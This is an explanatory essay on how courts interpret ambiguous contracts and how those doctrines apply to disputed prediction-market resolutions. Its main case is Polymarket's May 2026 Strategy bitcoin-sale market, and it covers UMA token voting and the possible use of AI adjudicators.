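# AI systems as adjudicators of ambiguous contracts and prediction markets

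## What makes a contract unclear, and how courts decide what it means

Adjudicating a contract requires deciding what its words mean, what happened, and whether what happened fits the words. Judges do this, as do arbitrators (private judges whom the parties agree to obey), insurers' claims staff, committees at trading platforms and, lately, some AI systems. An adjudicator can get one of these decisions right and another wrong. A judge may read a clause correctly but get the facts wrong, and a system that is excellent at finding facts may still have no good way of reading a badly written rule.

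AI is used or has been tested in several parts of this work. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Researchers have tested language models, AI systems that can read rules and evidence and write a reasoned answer, as judges of whether the event happened. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that pays out automatically when it receives a report that its conditions have been met. The program cannot check outside events itself, so it relies on a mechanism called an oracle to supply these reports. An optimistic oracle accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it within a set time, and some developers have used language models to propose answers. The American Arbitration Association has an AI arbitrator for certain construction disputes, and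 insurers use AI in handling claims.

A market on the Super Bowl of February 2026 raised all three questions at once. Users of two platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, traded about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the halftime show. According to the law firm Steptoe, she appeared briefly, danced and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Polymarket paid the Yes side because it counted a live, in-person presence as a performance. Kalshi's rulebook excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, so the word's meaning was fairly settled there, and the difficulty was the factual question of whether she had sung at all. Kalshi applied a clause that gave it sole discretion over ambiguities its rules did not address. It froze trading and paid both sides at the last traded price, 74 cents for a No share and 26 cents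 for a Yes share. One Yes trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of these markets, and asked for roughly $3,700.

### Ways for a text to be unclear

Lawyers tend to call all unclear wording ambiguous. It is worth being fussier, because the remedy differs from case to case.

Some contract terms are vague, such as "hard, dark red Macintosh apples", an example from *Contract Interpretation Redux* (Schwartz and Scott, 2010). Everyone knows what the words mean, but nobody can say exactly how hard or how red an apple must be. More reading will not help much, so somebody has to decide which apples qualify.

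Other words have two distinct meanings that a careful reader can see before knowing any facts. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints an example from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US contract law. A pipe manufacturer owes a royalty of 50 cents per thousand feet for a yearly output of up to 5 million feet, and 30 cents per thousand for an output over 5 million. The lower rate could apply to the whole output once it passes 5 million feet, or only to the excess. If it applies to the whole, a year of 4 million feet costs $2,000 and a year of 6 million costs $1,800. If it applies only to the excess, the 6 million feet cost $2,800. The Restatement treats the whole-output reading as more literal but rejects it because the royalty would fall as production rose.

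Ambiguity can also stay hidden until the facts come out. The standard case is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, decided by England's Court of Exchequer in 1864. Raffles had sold 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered the December cotton, and the buyers, who said they had meant the October ship, refused it. The seller's lawyer argued that the ship hardly mattered, because the contract named it only so that the deal would lapse if it sank. Chief Baron Pollock replied that this was like selling goods in warehouse A and delivering the same kind of goods from warehouse B. The buyers' lawyer then argued that the contract had a latent ambiguity, since its text seemed clear until one learned of the second ship, and that without agreement on a ship there was no contract. The judges stopped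 him and found for the buyers.

The judges gave no reasons. Textbooks commonly say the case held that the parties never had a "meeting of the minds", but that theory comes from the winning lawyer's argument. One could just as easily say the parties agreed on "a ship named Peerless" under a shared mistake.

A contract may have a gap because the parties never foresaw an issue, or because raising it would have been awkward. Under section 204 of the Restatement, if the missing term is essential, a court supplies one that is reasonable in the circumstances, such as delivery within a reasonable time. The Restatement warns against treating this as interpretation. If the parties had no view on the issue, the court should look to community standards of fairness instead of imagining a negotiation that never took place.

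Clauses can also conflict. In another of the Restatement's examples, two people exchanging land promise a broker his commission "upon the signing of this agreement", but the last sentence makes it payable on the transfer of the properties. One party had refused to sign until that sentence was added. The Restatement gives effect to both clauses, so the broker is paid only after both the signing and the transfer. If the clauses can't be reconciled, specific terms outweigh general ones, and separately negotiated terms outweigh standard ones.

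These problems also predict disputes in prediction markets. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, from the newsletter Free Systems, reports what happened when researchers had a language model grade 10,000 sets of resolution rules, the published texts that fix what counts as Yes or No, from Kalshi and Polymarket. Three flaws stood out as predictors of a later dispute: a vaguely defined core question (vagueness), doubt about which entity counts (the Peerless problem), and no named source for settling the matter (a gap). The researchers add that events that are hard to call may also be hard to write rules for, so better wording might prevent fewer disputes than the correlation suggests.

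### What is chicken?

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York considered extensive evidence about the meaning of one word, "chicken". A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes. It wanted young birds for broiling and frying, but the larger birds, of 2½ to 3 pounds, were stewing hens. Dictionary definitions supported both sides.

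Judge Henry Friendly started with the contract. The buyer argued that the smaller birds had to be young, since old hens do not come in that size, and that the larger ones therefore had to be young too. Friendly was not persuaded, because a seller can fill an order for apples of two sizes with two kinds of apple. He then considered the cables before the sale, which were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer said it had chosen the English word because the German *Huhn* also covers stewing hens. But the seller testified that he had asked the buyer's go-between what kind of chickens were wanted and was told "any kind". Witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed with each other. Department of Agriculture regulations, which the contract arguably brought in by calling for government inspection, listed stewing chicken as one of six classes of chicken. The price also counted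 against the buyer, which had offered 33 cents a pound when young birds of that weight sold for 35 to 37 and could hardly have expected the seller to trade at a loss.

When a contract's wording is unclear, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. Judge Friendly held that the buyer, who was suing, had to prove the narrower sense of "chicken" and had failed to. He did not quite hold that the word meant any chicken. If the burden had been on the seller, the same evidence might have produced the opposite winner.

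### Plain meaning and the parol evidence rule

The judge in that case heard nearly all the evidence, but many courts would not have. Under the plain meaning rule, a court that finds the words clear applies them in their ordinary sense and hears no outside evidence of what the parties meant. A separate rule, the parol evidence rule, governs which terms belong to the contract. Once the parties have put their final agreement in writing, neither may use earlier talks or drafts to contradict it or, if the writing is complete, to add to it.

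Schwartz and Scott illustrate the difference with a buyer who says that the goods are of the wrong quality. The buyer offers the court the goods, the written specifications, two memoranda exchanged before signing, and an account of the parties' conversations. A textualist court, which follows the strict versions of both rules, looks at the goods and the specifications. A contextualist court also reads the memoranda and sometimes hears about the conversations. Neither kind of court interprets a word using only a dictionary. Schwartz and Scott, the best-known defenders of the textualist side, call such literalism impossible because a court always sees the whole contract and the parties' accounts of what they did.

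Strict rules help a party that drafted carefully and anyone who wants the case over quickly, since a judge can often decide a question of clear text without a trial. They hurt a party that relied on an understanding that was never written down. In theory, they don't make outcomes any less predictable, but that assumes judges agree on when words are clear and on what the clear words mean. A few US judges have recently asked language models that second question.

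Two courts found opposite plain meanings in the same clause during the litigation that ended with the California Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.* (1968). A contractor had agreed to replace the metal cover of a utility's steam turbine and to indemnify (compensate) the utility "against all loss, damage, expense and liability" from injury to property in the course of the work. The cover fell on the turbine, and repairs cost $25,144.51. The dispute was over whether the promise covered the utility's own turbine or only claims by outsiders whose property the work had damaged. The trial judge remarked that this was the classic wording for outsiders' claims, but held that the plain language covered the turbine as well and refused to hear the contractor's evidence. On the first appeal, as Klass (2016) points out in *On Plain Meaning and Pacific Gas*, the judges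 held that the clause plainly covered only outsiders' claims.

### Context and purpose

Chief Justice Roger Traynor, writing for the California Supreme Court, thought the method itself was at fault because a judge who excludes outside evidence when the words look clear is relying on the judge's own experience of language, which the parties may not have shared. Under Traynor's test, outside evidence is admissible if it helps to prove a meaning "to which the language of the instrument is reasonably susceptible". The court sent the case back so that the contractor could offer evidence of what the utility's own agents had admitted and how the parties had behaved under similar contracts. Evidence still may not add to the written terms or change them. Courts applying Traynor's rule must therefore constantly decide whether evidence explains a term or changes it, and the distinction is not sharp.

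The Restatement comes from the same school, and its Section 201 sets out whose meaning prevails. If both parties meant the same thing, the contract means that, even if an outsider would read it differently. If they meant different things, and only one of them knew or had reason to know what the other meant, the other party's meaning prevails. If neither knew or had reason to know, or both did, neither is bound by the other's meaning and there may be no contract. This last rule is the usual explanation for the case of the two ships.

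Under Section 202 of the Restatement, courts read words in light of all the circumstances and give great weight to the parties' principal purpose if they can determine it. The resulting interpretation can depart far from the text. In one of the Restatement's examples, a divorced father promises $1,200 a year for his son until the son enters college, and $2,200 a year during higher education. The son finishes school at 19 and joins the army. Because he has not entered college, the text still requires the father to pay $1,200 a year. Under the Restatement, a court would excuse the payments during military service if it found that the agreement's main purpose was to provide for the son's maintenance and education. The preferences in Section 203, such as the one for readings that leave no clause useless, are more limited. They apply only in choosing among reasonable interpretations and do not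 override evidence of what the parties meant.

This approach most favors a party whose actual understanding of the words differed from their dictionary meaning. But more cases go to trial, and someone who has only the document cannot be sure how a court will rule.

Scholars disagree about how many US states follow each approach. Schwartz and Scott, using Scott's 2009 survey, count 38 textualist states, led by New York, and 9 contextualist ones, of which California is the most important. But Cunningham (2018), in *Contract Interpretation 2.0*, found that scholars in the two camps had classified the same states in opposite ways, so the 38-to-9 count is less informative than it seems. Judges probably mix the methods more than their stated rules suggest.

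### The English cases

English judges have moved along the same scale in three decisions over twenty years. The first was the House of Lords' *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997). Many elderly homeowners had followed bad advice to mortgage their houses and invest the money. A compensation fund paid them in return for their legal claims. The transfer form let them keep "any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" against their mortgage lender that would reduce what they owed it. By ordinary grammar, they kept every such claim. The fund argued that they kept only claims for rescission, that is, to have the mortgage undone. That reading requires moving words across the bracket, as if the form had read "any claim sounding in rescission (whether for undue influence or otherwise)".

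Lord Hoffmann, for the majority, read the clause as if its words had been moved. He thought the grammatical reading made the bracket absurd, like a lease that forbids "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)". A plain-language note with the form had also told investors that they were giving up all their claims against others. His general principle was that a document means what a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood them to mean, which is different from the meaning of its words. Such a person sometimes concludes that the parties used the wrong words or syntax. The background includes almost anything that the parties could reasonably have known, except their negotiations and private intentions. English courts hear evidence of those only when a party asks them to correct the document itself.

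Lord Lloyd dissented. He wrote that purpose is a useful guide where one can identify it with reasonable certainty, but that "creative interpretation is another thing altogether". In his view, an ordinary investor reading the form would have thought he was keeping his claims.

Attitudes had changed eighteen years later, when the UK Supreme Court decided *Arnold v Britton and Others* (2015). The case concerned holiday chalets in South Wales on 99-year leases. In 25 of the leases, the tenant paid a yearly service charge of £90 that rose by 10 per cent every year. In most of the older leases on the same site, the charge rose by 10 per cent every three years, or roughly 3 per cent a year. After thirty years, the charge would be about £1,570 with annual increases and £233 with three-yearly ones. By 2072, according to figures in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Contractual interpretation and implied terms*,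 each tenant with annual increases would be paying over £550,000 a year.

The tenants asked the court to read in the words "up to", so that they would pay a fair share of the landlord's actual costs, capped at the stated sum. The majority refused. According to McCormick's (2015) summary in *Arnold v Britton & Ors*, Lord Neuberger said in the leading judgment that judges should not use commercial common sense to undervalue the language of a clause, though they can depart from the natural meaning more readily when the words are less clear. JHA's *Supreme Court rules on principles of contractual interpretation* notes that common sense matters only as reasonable people would have seen things on the date of the contract, not in hindsight, and that inflation in Britain had been above 10 per cent for much of the 1970s. Lord Carnwath dissented. As UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* describes, he started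 from the clause's commercial purpose, which was to let the landlord recover the cost of services, and a charge many times that cost does not fit that purpose.

In *Wood v Capita Insurance Services Ltd* (2017), the UK Supreme Court denied that anything had changed. Capita had bought an insurance broker, and the sellers had promised to cover losses "following and arising out of claims or complaints" registered with the financial regulator about mis-selling (the clause is quoted in RPC's *Contractual interpretation* (2017)). Mis-selling came to light, but the broker had reported itself and no customer had complained. Capita lost because the clause did not cover the loss, even though a buyer would want such a loss covered. Capita had also missed a two-year deadline for a separate claim under the sellers' warranties, and the court declined to "improve their bargain".

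Lord Hodge's judgment treats textualism and contextualism as tools, and how much each counts depends on the document. A close reading of the text may be enough for a long, complex contract negotiated by skilled professionals, but a short or informal one requires more attention to the background. Even a professional contract may contain unclear provisions because the lawyers ran out of time or could not agree. The judge should test each rival reading against the rest of the contract and against its commercial consequences, in either order. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a great deal to the individual judge. In a lecture soon afterwards, quoted by Newington-Bridges (2017), in *Wood v Capita Insurance Services [2017] UKSC 24*, Lord Sumption, who had sat on the case, complained that speculating about the motives of businessmen is "a luxurious occupation" for judges.

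### Trade usage and the parties' own conduct

Some background evidence is more reliable than guesses about motive. Usage of trade is the way people in a line of business regularly use a term. Course of dealing is how the same two parties behaved under earlier contracts, and course of performance is how they have behaved under this one. Section 203 of the Restatement ranks express terms first, then course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade.

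Trade usage can change what a number in a contract means. A contract for horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein" is satisfied by 49.5 per cent if both parties know that their trade treats the two as equal. Traynor collected older Californian examples in which a "ton" in a lease meant 2,240 pounds instead of the statutory 2,000, and "United Kingdom" in a film contract included Ireland. The parties' conduct can be even stronger evidence, since people rarely keep paying for years under a reading they reject. But if several railroads agree to share the costs of another line on a "wheelage basis" and then pay for years in proportion to their shareholdings, their payments prove nothing about the word, because shareholding is not a possible meaning of "wheelage".

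Evidence of trade usage helps insiders but is risky for newcomers, who may find that a common word has a special meaning in the trade. Courts therefore limit its use against them. The seller in *Frigaliment* had only just entered the poultry trade. To hold it to a trade meaning, the buyer had to prove either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that the usage was so well established and universal that the seller could be presumed to know it. This safeguard keeps the loss of predictability modest within a trade. Parties who don't share a trade usually have no usage to prove.

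### Rules that protect one side

The doctrines described so far help courts find out what the parties meant. Courts also have rules for cases where they can't tell, and rules for correcting the answer they reach.

Under *contra proferentem*, a court reads an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The rule requires little evidence beyond proof of who chose the words. *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina appeal reprinted in Open Casebook, gives three reasons for the rule: the drafter has probably looked after its own interests, is more likely to have known of the uncertainty, and may have left the meaning obscure on purpose. In that case, a developer owed extra rent unless he had prepared all the land for building leases by a certain date. One lot had roads, water and sewers but no building. The landowner had understood the clause to require buildings, but the developer had not.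 The trial judge awarded the landowner $93,695.75 on the ground that the developer had drafted the clause. The appeal court held that the rule did not apply and reversed the award, because both sides were experienced and had negotiated the clause, and nothing showed which of them had chosen the words. It sent the case back for the trial judge to determine whether either party had reason to know what the other meant.

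The rule that unclear terms are read against the party that wrote them helps consumers and policyholders most, and it is quite predictable where it applies. It fits prediction markets badly because the platform writes the terms and the traders on both sides only accept them, so reading the terms against the platform does not decide which traders win.

The doctrine of reasonable expectations goes further, since it can override clear words. Under section 211 of the Restatement, a term in a standard form is not part of the contract if the party supplying the form had reason to believe that the customer would not have signed knowing the term was there. Courts in some states apply a stronger version to insurance, and give policyholders the cover they could reasonably have expected even if a careful reading of the policy would have shown that they did not have it. Courts consider how the company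 sold the policy and how prominent and unusual the term was. The doctrine helps ordinary customers, but it probably reduces predictability more than any other doctrine here, because even clear drafting cannot make the company entirely safe. Another part of section 211 supports predictability, because it requires courts, wherever reasonable, to read a standard form the same way for everyone in the same position, regardless of what each of them knew about it.

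Under the implied covenant of good faith, in section 205, a party must not use a contractual power to defeat the other side's bargain. This duty matters most where a contract leaves something to one party's discretion, as Kalshi's rules did in the Cardi B market. A court will then examine how and why that party used its discretion, which protects the other party. Judges differ about what counts as bad faith, so the outcome is harder to predict, but most will not use the duty to cancel an express term.

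Reformation, which English lawyers call rectification, corrects a document that fails to record what the parties agreed, as when a typist drops a zero and both sides sign without noticing. The court admits drafts and negotiations that it would otherwise exclude, because they are the only way to prove the mistake, and US courts require clear and convincing proof. Reformation protects the party that the mistake would have hurt. It makes contracts only slightly less predictable, because the standard of proof is high and section 155 of the Restatement protects third parties, such as people who bought in good faith relying on the document. Because of that protection, courts can seldom reform a contract that trades all day on an exchange.

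### The letter and the spirit

The doctrines reflect a disagreement about whether to follow the letter of a contract (what its words say) or its spirit (what it was evidently meant to achieve). Bayern describes this as a tension between doing justice in the individual case and having rules that apply generally. An AI adjudicator needs instructions on how to choose between letter and spirit, just as a judge needs a doctrine.

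One argument for reading a contract literally is that strangers rely on its words. Most of the chalet leases had passed to people who took no part in the original deal, and a share in a prediction market may have a dozen owners in a day. These buyers can read the contract but cannot know what its drafters told each other. This seems to justify ignoring only private context. Buyers can also see the contract's title, its obvious aim and the public facts of the time, and they may rely on those just as heavily as on the wording. An adjudicator who considers only what any buyer could have known will therefore not surprise them.

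The other main argument is cost, which Schwartz and Scott make precise. Suppose that a court with only the text in front of it would get the amount of an award right on average, sometimes giving too much and sometimes too little. More evidence would narrow the spread of the awards without changing the average, but it costs money. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average result, will not pay for the narrower spread. Schwartz and Scott concede that a court is more likely to be accurate if it sees more evidence, but argue that the accuracy is not always worth the cost. They want textualism to be a default that firms can change, and complain that contextualist courts do not allow firms that choice.

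The argument depends on the errors cancelling out. If one side writes all the forms, the errors may favor that side every time, and then the average is wrong too. The argument also depends on the parties having many contracts, as firms do. Schwartz and Scott confine their theory to deals between businesses, and a person with one insurance claim or one large bet has good reason to care how widely rulings vary around the average.

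The first argument for following a contract's spirit is that people make drafting errors. Nobody wanted a royalty that fell as output rose, and holding the parties to it would enforce something neither had agreed to. But an apparent error may be a deal that one side later regrets. Lord Hodge warned in *Wood* that a strange clause may be a negotiated compromise, or that one side may have agreed to something that did not serve its interests. Judges who correct apparent errors will sometimes change terms that the parties meant. That risk is much smaller with the royalty, where the literal reading makes no sense for either party, than with the chalets, where it was very good for the landlord.

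The remaining worry is opportunism. Strict reading rewards a party who finds an accident of wording and insists on it, but Schwartz and Scott point out that broad reading can be exploited too. A buyer who has promised to take "a minimum of 2000 units" and no longer wants them can claim that in this industry a minimum is only an estimate. Sometimes such a claim is true, as with the horsemeat. The way to find out is to look at what people did before the dispute. In *Frigaliment*, one of the buyer's witnesses testified that he would definitely understand "chicken" to mean a broiler. Judge Friendly gave this testimony little weight because the witness had been careful to write "broiler" in his own orders when he wanted broilers.

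## The Strategy bitcoin market: a sale made in time but reported late

Strategy, the bitcoin-holding company formerly called MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May 2026 and reported the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had a contract on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, and it paid the traders who had bet on No. Hardly anyone denied the sale or its dates. The dispute was over whether evidence that comes out after a deadline can prove that something happened before it, and Polymarket's rules did not address that.

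### How Polymarket settles a market

Polymarket's international platform leaves resolution to UMA, a crypto project that runs an optimistic oracle. When a market is ready to resolve, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone else then has two hours to dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency debate the question on Discord for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours. Polymarket says a proposer who wins the vote also collects half the disputer's bond, while one who proposed wrongly or too early loses the whole bond.

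Each token carries one vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their tokens to the winning side, as Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for the financial weekly Barron's. The system penalizes disagreement with the majority because it has no other measure of the truth. UMA's designers rely on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that strangers who want to give the same answer will pick the one that stands out, which is usually the true one. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that most cases that reach adjudication have no such focal point, since people with an obvious case would settle it to save the cost. That objection applies only partly here, because anonymous traders cannot negotiate a settlement with each other, and someone with a large losing position may find $750 worth paying even in a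 plain case.

When a case really is unclear, though, voters have little to coordinate on except each other. Devor describes a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. The price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents without any fresh news of a conversation, apparently because a voter with about a tenth of the votes had announced a Yes vote on Discord.

Until September 2025 anyone could make the first proposal. Beginners often got it wrong, and some people encouraged them so that they could dispute the answer and profit, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025). UMA therefore let Polymarket restrict proposing to a whitelist of approved addresses. The first list had 37 addresses, and joining required more than 20 proposals in three months with over 95 per cent accuracy. Those 37 had made 96 per cent of recent proposals and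 were right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for everyone else. Some of the 37 addresses belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025).

In the first month of the restriction, incorrect proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent compared with August, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). UMA then relaxed the standard to five proposals in six months at 95 per cent accuracy. By November the list had grown to 177 addresses, and anyone not on it can still dispute a proposal.

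These figures come from UMA and cover one month on either side of the change, and "accurate" can only mean that a proposal matched the outcome UMA's process finally accepted. A large drop is still believable, because careless and premature proposals are easy to prevent with a list of experienced people. The list helps much less when a market's rules are unclear, because experienced people also disagree about how to read them. Critics made roughly this point in August 2025, when they told Polymarket to write more explicit rules instead. Disputes did not stay low as trading grew. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier.

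### From the filing to the vote

Strategy owned more than 843,000 bitcoins and had sold none since December 2022. Its best-known figure, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. Polymarket offered a series of contracts with the same text but different deadlines. Each would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 pm New York time on the date in its title, and No otherwise. The primary source was information from the company together with on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transfers), and the secondary source was a consensus of credible reporting.

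A trader known as willo2 bet about $5,000 on Yes a few days before the deadline, after noticing that Strategy had moved about $30 million of bitcoin to a wallet at the exchange Coinbase. This is the trader's own account, which Cross relates in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The deadline passed on a Sunday night without an announcement. On Monday, Strategy disclosed in a Form 8-K, which US companies use to report significant events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had sold the 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. It sold them for about $2.5 million to help pay distributions on its preferred stock.

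The 31 May contract was still trading. In an analysis for clients, the crypto finance firm Galaxy (2026) reports that the price of Yes shares jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One buyer took roughly 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents, expecting each to pay $1. The trader willo2 also bought heavily after rereading the rules and the filing, and later put the loss at $500,000.

At 1 pm New York time, Polymarket added a note headed "Additional context" to the market's page. The note ended, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Within seconds, Yes was trading below one cent.

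Accounts differ about when No was first proposed. Galaxy says this happened after the note. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) says it happened before anyone had noticed the filing, which would make No a sensible answer on the evidence then available. Traders disputed No twice, and the question went to the token holders. On 3 June, 98.6 per cent of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The contracts for 30 June and 31 December had already resolved Yes without dispute.

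Published figures for the amount traded run from $60 million to $301 million. The lowest is the clearest because it covers a single contract. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) gives "more than $60 million" for the 31 May contract, before the vote had ended. Coinspeaker reported $80 million on 2 June, Galaxy $301 million on 3 June, Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* roughly $150 million on 4 June, and Cross $175.2 million. None of these four sources specifies whether its figure covers one contract or several. Trading continued during the dispute, which may account for some of the spread, but it can't explain why Galaxy's figure is twice the one Blockport gave a day later. The larger figures probably include contracts with other deadlines. All five figures measure volume, which counts a share each time it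 changes hands, so they are a poor guide to what anyone lost.

### The date of the sale or the date of the news

The Yes side argued that the date of the sale should determine the outcome. The No side answered that the date of confirmation must determine it, because on 31 May there was no public basis for resolving the market Yes.

The original wording favors Yes. Its deadline applies to the verb "sells", and none of the published terms required a filing, an announcement or a news report by any date. The contract's evident purpose also favors Yes, since people were betting on whether Saylor's company would break his promise. Because the wording and purpose agree, this case is easier than the chalet leases or the pipe royalty.

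The rules set no cut-off for evidence. A market needs one, because otherwise the holders of No could never safely be paid. But a court that fills a gap in a contract looks for a reasonable term, and it is hard to see why a reasonable cut-off would fall at the same minute as the deadline for the event. Companies report their actions afterwards. With a deadline on a Sunday night, a cut-off with no delay would have made a weekend sale almost impossible to count, even though the rules covered any sale up to 11:59 pm.

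The named source also supports Yes, because an 8-K is information from the company and this one gave the dates. Named sources can be wrong. Protos describes a Polymarket contract on spending cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency in which the designated website showed more than $3 billion of cuts based on false claims. Here, the source and the facts matched. The on-chain data support Yes less than some traders suggested, because moving coins to an exchange is not selling them, and the transfer that willo2 spotted was about twelve times the size of the sale. An adjudicator forced to answer at midnight on 31 May would have been right to find no confirmed sale, but the No side's case depends on treating midnight as the moment of decision.

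Polymarket's note was ambiguous. Polymarket wrote in the first sentence that no source had "confirmed that MicroStrategy sold Bitcoin within the market's timeframe". If the timeframe applies to the sale, the sentence was false by the time Polymarket posted it, because the company had confirmed a sale within that period. If it applies to the confirmation, the sentence was true, but Polymarket was assuming the disputed requirement that the confirmation also had to come within the timeframe. It stated that requirement explicitly only in the second sentence.

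Past practice gives the No side little support. *Polymarket Clarification*, from the independent reference site PolymarketGuide, reports that in an earlier disputed market, Polymarket announced an hour before voting began that information published after the deadline could still decide the result. This is only one ruling, but it is the opposite of the Strategy note. The June and December contracts are weaker evidence than angry traders claimed, because Strategy's filing came before both deadlines and the contracts would have resolved Yes on either reading. They do show that everyone accepted the filing as proof of a sale.

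Experienced voters may also have had unwritten conventions in mind. PolymarketGuide keeps an archive, *All Precedents*, of "implicit rules" drawn from earlier UMA votes, and tells readers that these supplement the written criteria without overriding them. A court would treat such conventions much as it treats trade usage, and would be reluctant to hold a newcomer to them. Galaxy doubts that most traders have ever seen the threads where these conventions appear.

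Prices are further evidence of how traders understood the contract. Yes shares still cost about 10 cents on the Monday morning, after the deadline but before the news. If everyone had thought later confirmation would not count, they should have cost almost nothing. After the news the price jumped to 80 cents and no higher, which suggests that most buyers read the rules as being about the sale but saw a real risk that Polymarket or UMA would read them differently. willo2 draws a similar conclusion from Polymarket keeping the market open past 31 May, but this is weaker evidence, because trading on Polymarket ordinarily continues until a dispute is over.

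Good faith is harder to judge from outside. Polymarket had reserved a power to add context, which its *How Are Markets Clarified* describes as meant for rare cases in which something happens that nobody foresaw when the market was created. A delay between a sale and its disclosure was easy to foresee. Cross quotes Polymarket's documentation, under which a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Some traders also accused insiders of knowing the note was coming and selling Yes shares to people who were buying on the news. They have published no proof and point only to the suspicious timing.

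There is a case for the note. A holder of No who saw the deadline pass without news could reasonably have thought the bet won, and a platform has to be able to settle its markets. The people who bought Yes at 76 cents on Monday were also betting on how Polymarket would rule, rather than on what Strategy would do. But those who bought Yes in May were betting on Strategy, and they lost too. Polymarket could have written a workable contract from the start on whether Strategy would *announce* a sale by 31 May, but under the text it did write, Yes was the better answer.

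Galaxy reached the same conclusion in stronger terms, calling the note a retroactive rule change. It disclosed that it held Yes shares in the market, which is a good reason to discount its rhetoric, but anyone can check its reading against the rules.

### A vote that followed the note

The 98.6 per cent figure is a poor measure of how good the No argument was, because voters follow Polymarket's clarifications in practice. Although Galaxy describes clarifications as officially non-binding, something that token holders "should" consider before they make the final decision, UMA's *What Are Prediction Market Clarifications* reports that voters have never gone against one. UMA presents this as a sign that clarifications ensure accuracy, but the voters' incentives explain it just as well. Voters lose tokens for being in the minority, so each needs to know what the others will do, and a public note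 from Polymarket gives them all that information at once.

The Trump–Xi market shows the effect more directly, because voting had begun before Polymarket commented. Trump had told reporters that he had talked to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation in March. Devor found that dozens of voters switched their votes when Polymarket posted that there was no consensus of credible reporting. The market resolved to No. In the Strategy market, willo2 complained before the result that UMA's voters would have to "ratify" the outcome whatever they thought of it, and that complaint seems right.

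So the effective adjudicator was whoever wrote the note at Polymarket. That person or committee heard no formal argument and gave no reasons, which is normal. PolymarketGuide's *Market Clarifications* says that Polymarket seldom explains its reasoning in detail and sometimes narrows a vague term in a way that contradicts what most traders had assumed. It can do this before an event, after it or during a dispute. Polymarket cannot reverse a finished UMA vote, but it can issue refunds. Galaxy cites a 2024 market about Barron Trump and the DJT token, where Polymarket disagreed with the outcome and refunded people. It did not issue refunds in the Strategy market.

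Ben Fielding, who runs the AI company Gensyn, responded to the Strategy dispute by calling for neutral AI settlement in place of token votes. That would remove voters who have money on the result, but it might not have changed the result in this case. If Polymarket had told a language model to treat the whole rules page as binding, including the note, the model would have answered No. To answer Yes, it would have needed permission to evaluate whether the note was a fair reading of the earlier text.

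Galaxy proposes that each market be labelled, when it is listed, as depending on either the event itself or its confirmation. The standard of evidence would also be set at listing, and neither could be changed later. For disputes over large sums, Galaxy would drop token voting or, at the least, exclude voters who hold a position in the market.

### Voters with money on the result

Nothing in UMA's system stops token holders from voting on their own bets, as Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published two weeks before the Strategy sale became public. Most voters are anonymous, but their votes and bets are recorded on public blockchains, so the Journal could match some of them. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, the Journal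 found that at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

Bloomberg found even more concentration in three years of votes. Cross quotes its finding that nine wallets accounted for about half of all the tokens ever voted on Polymarket questions, and had essentially always voted together and won.

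Devor's figures on conflicts of interest are higher than the Journal's. Barron's took a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA had decided over four months, and in 36 of them some voters had live bets on the question. In all 36, those voters voted the way they had bet. The gap between 36 in 50 and the Journal's one in five is too wide to be chance. The two newsrooms may have matched wallets differently, or the practice may have spread, since they covered different periods. Neither could see bets that voters placed from unconnected wallets, so both figures could be too low.

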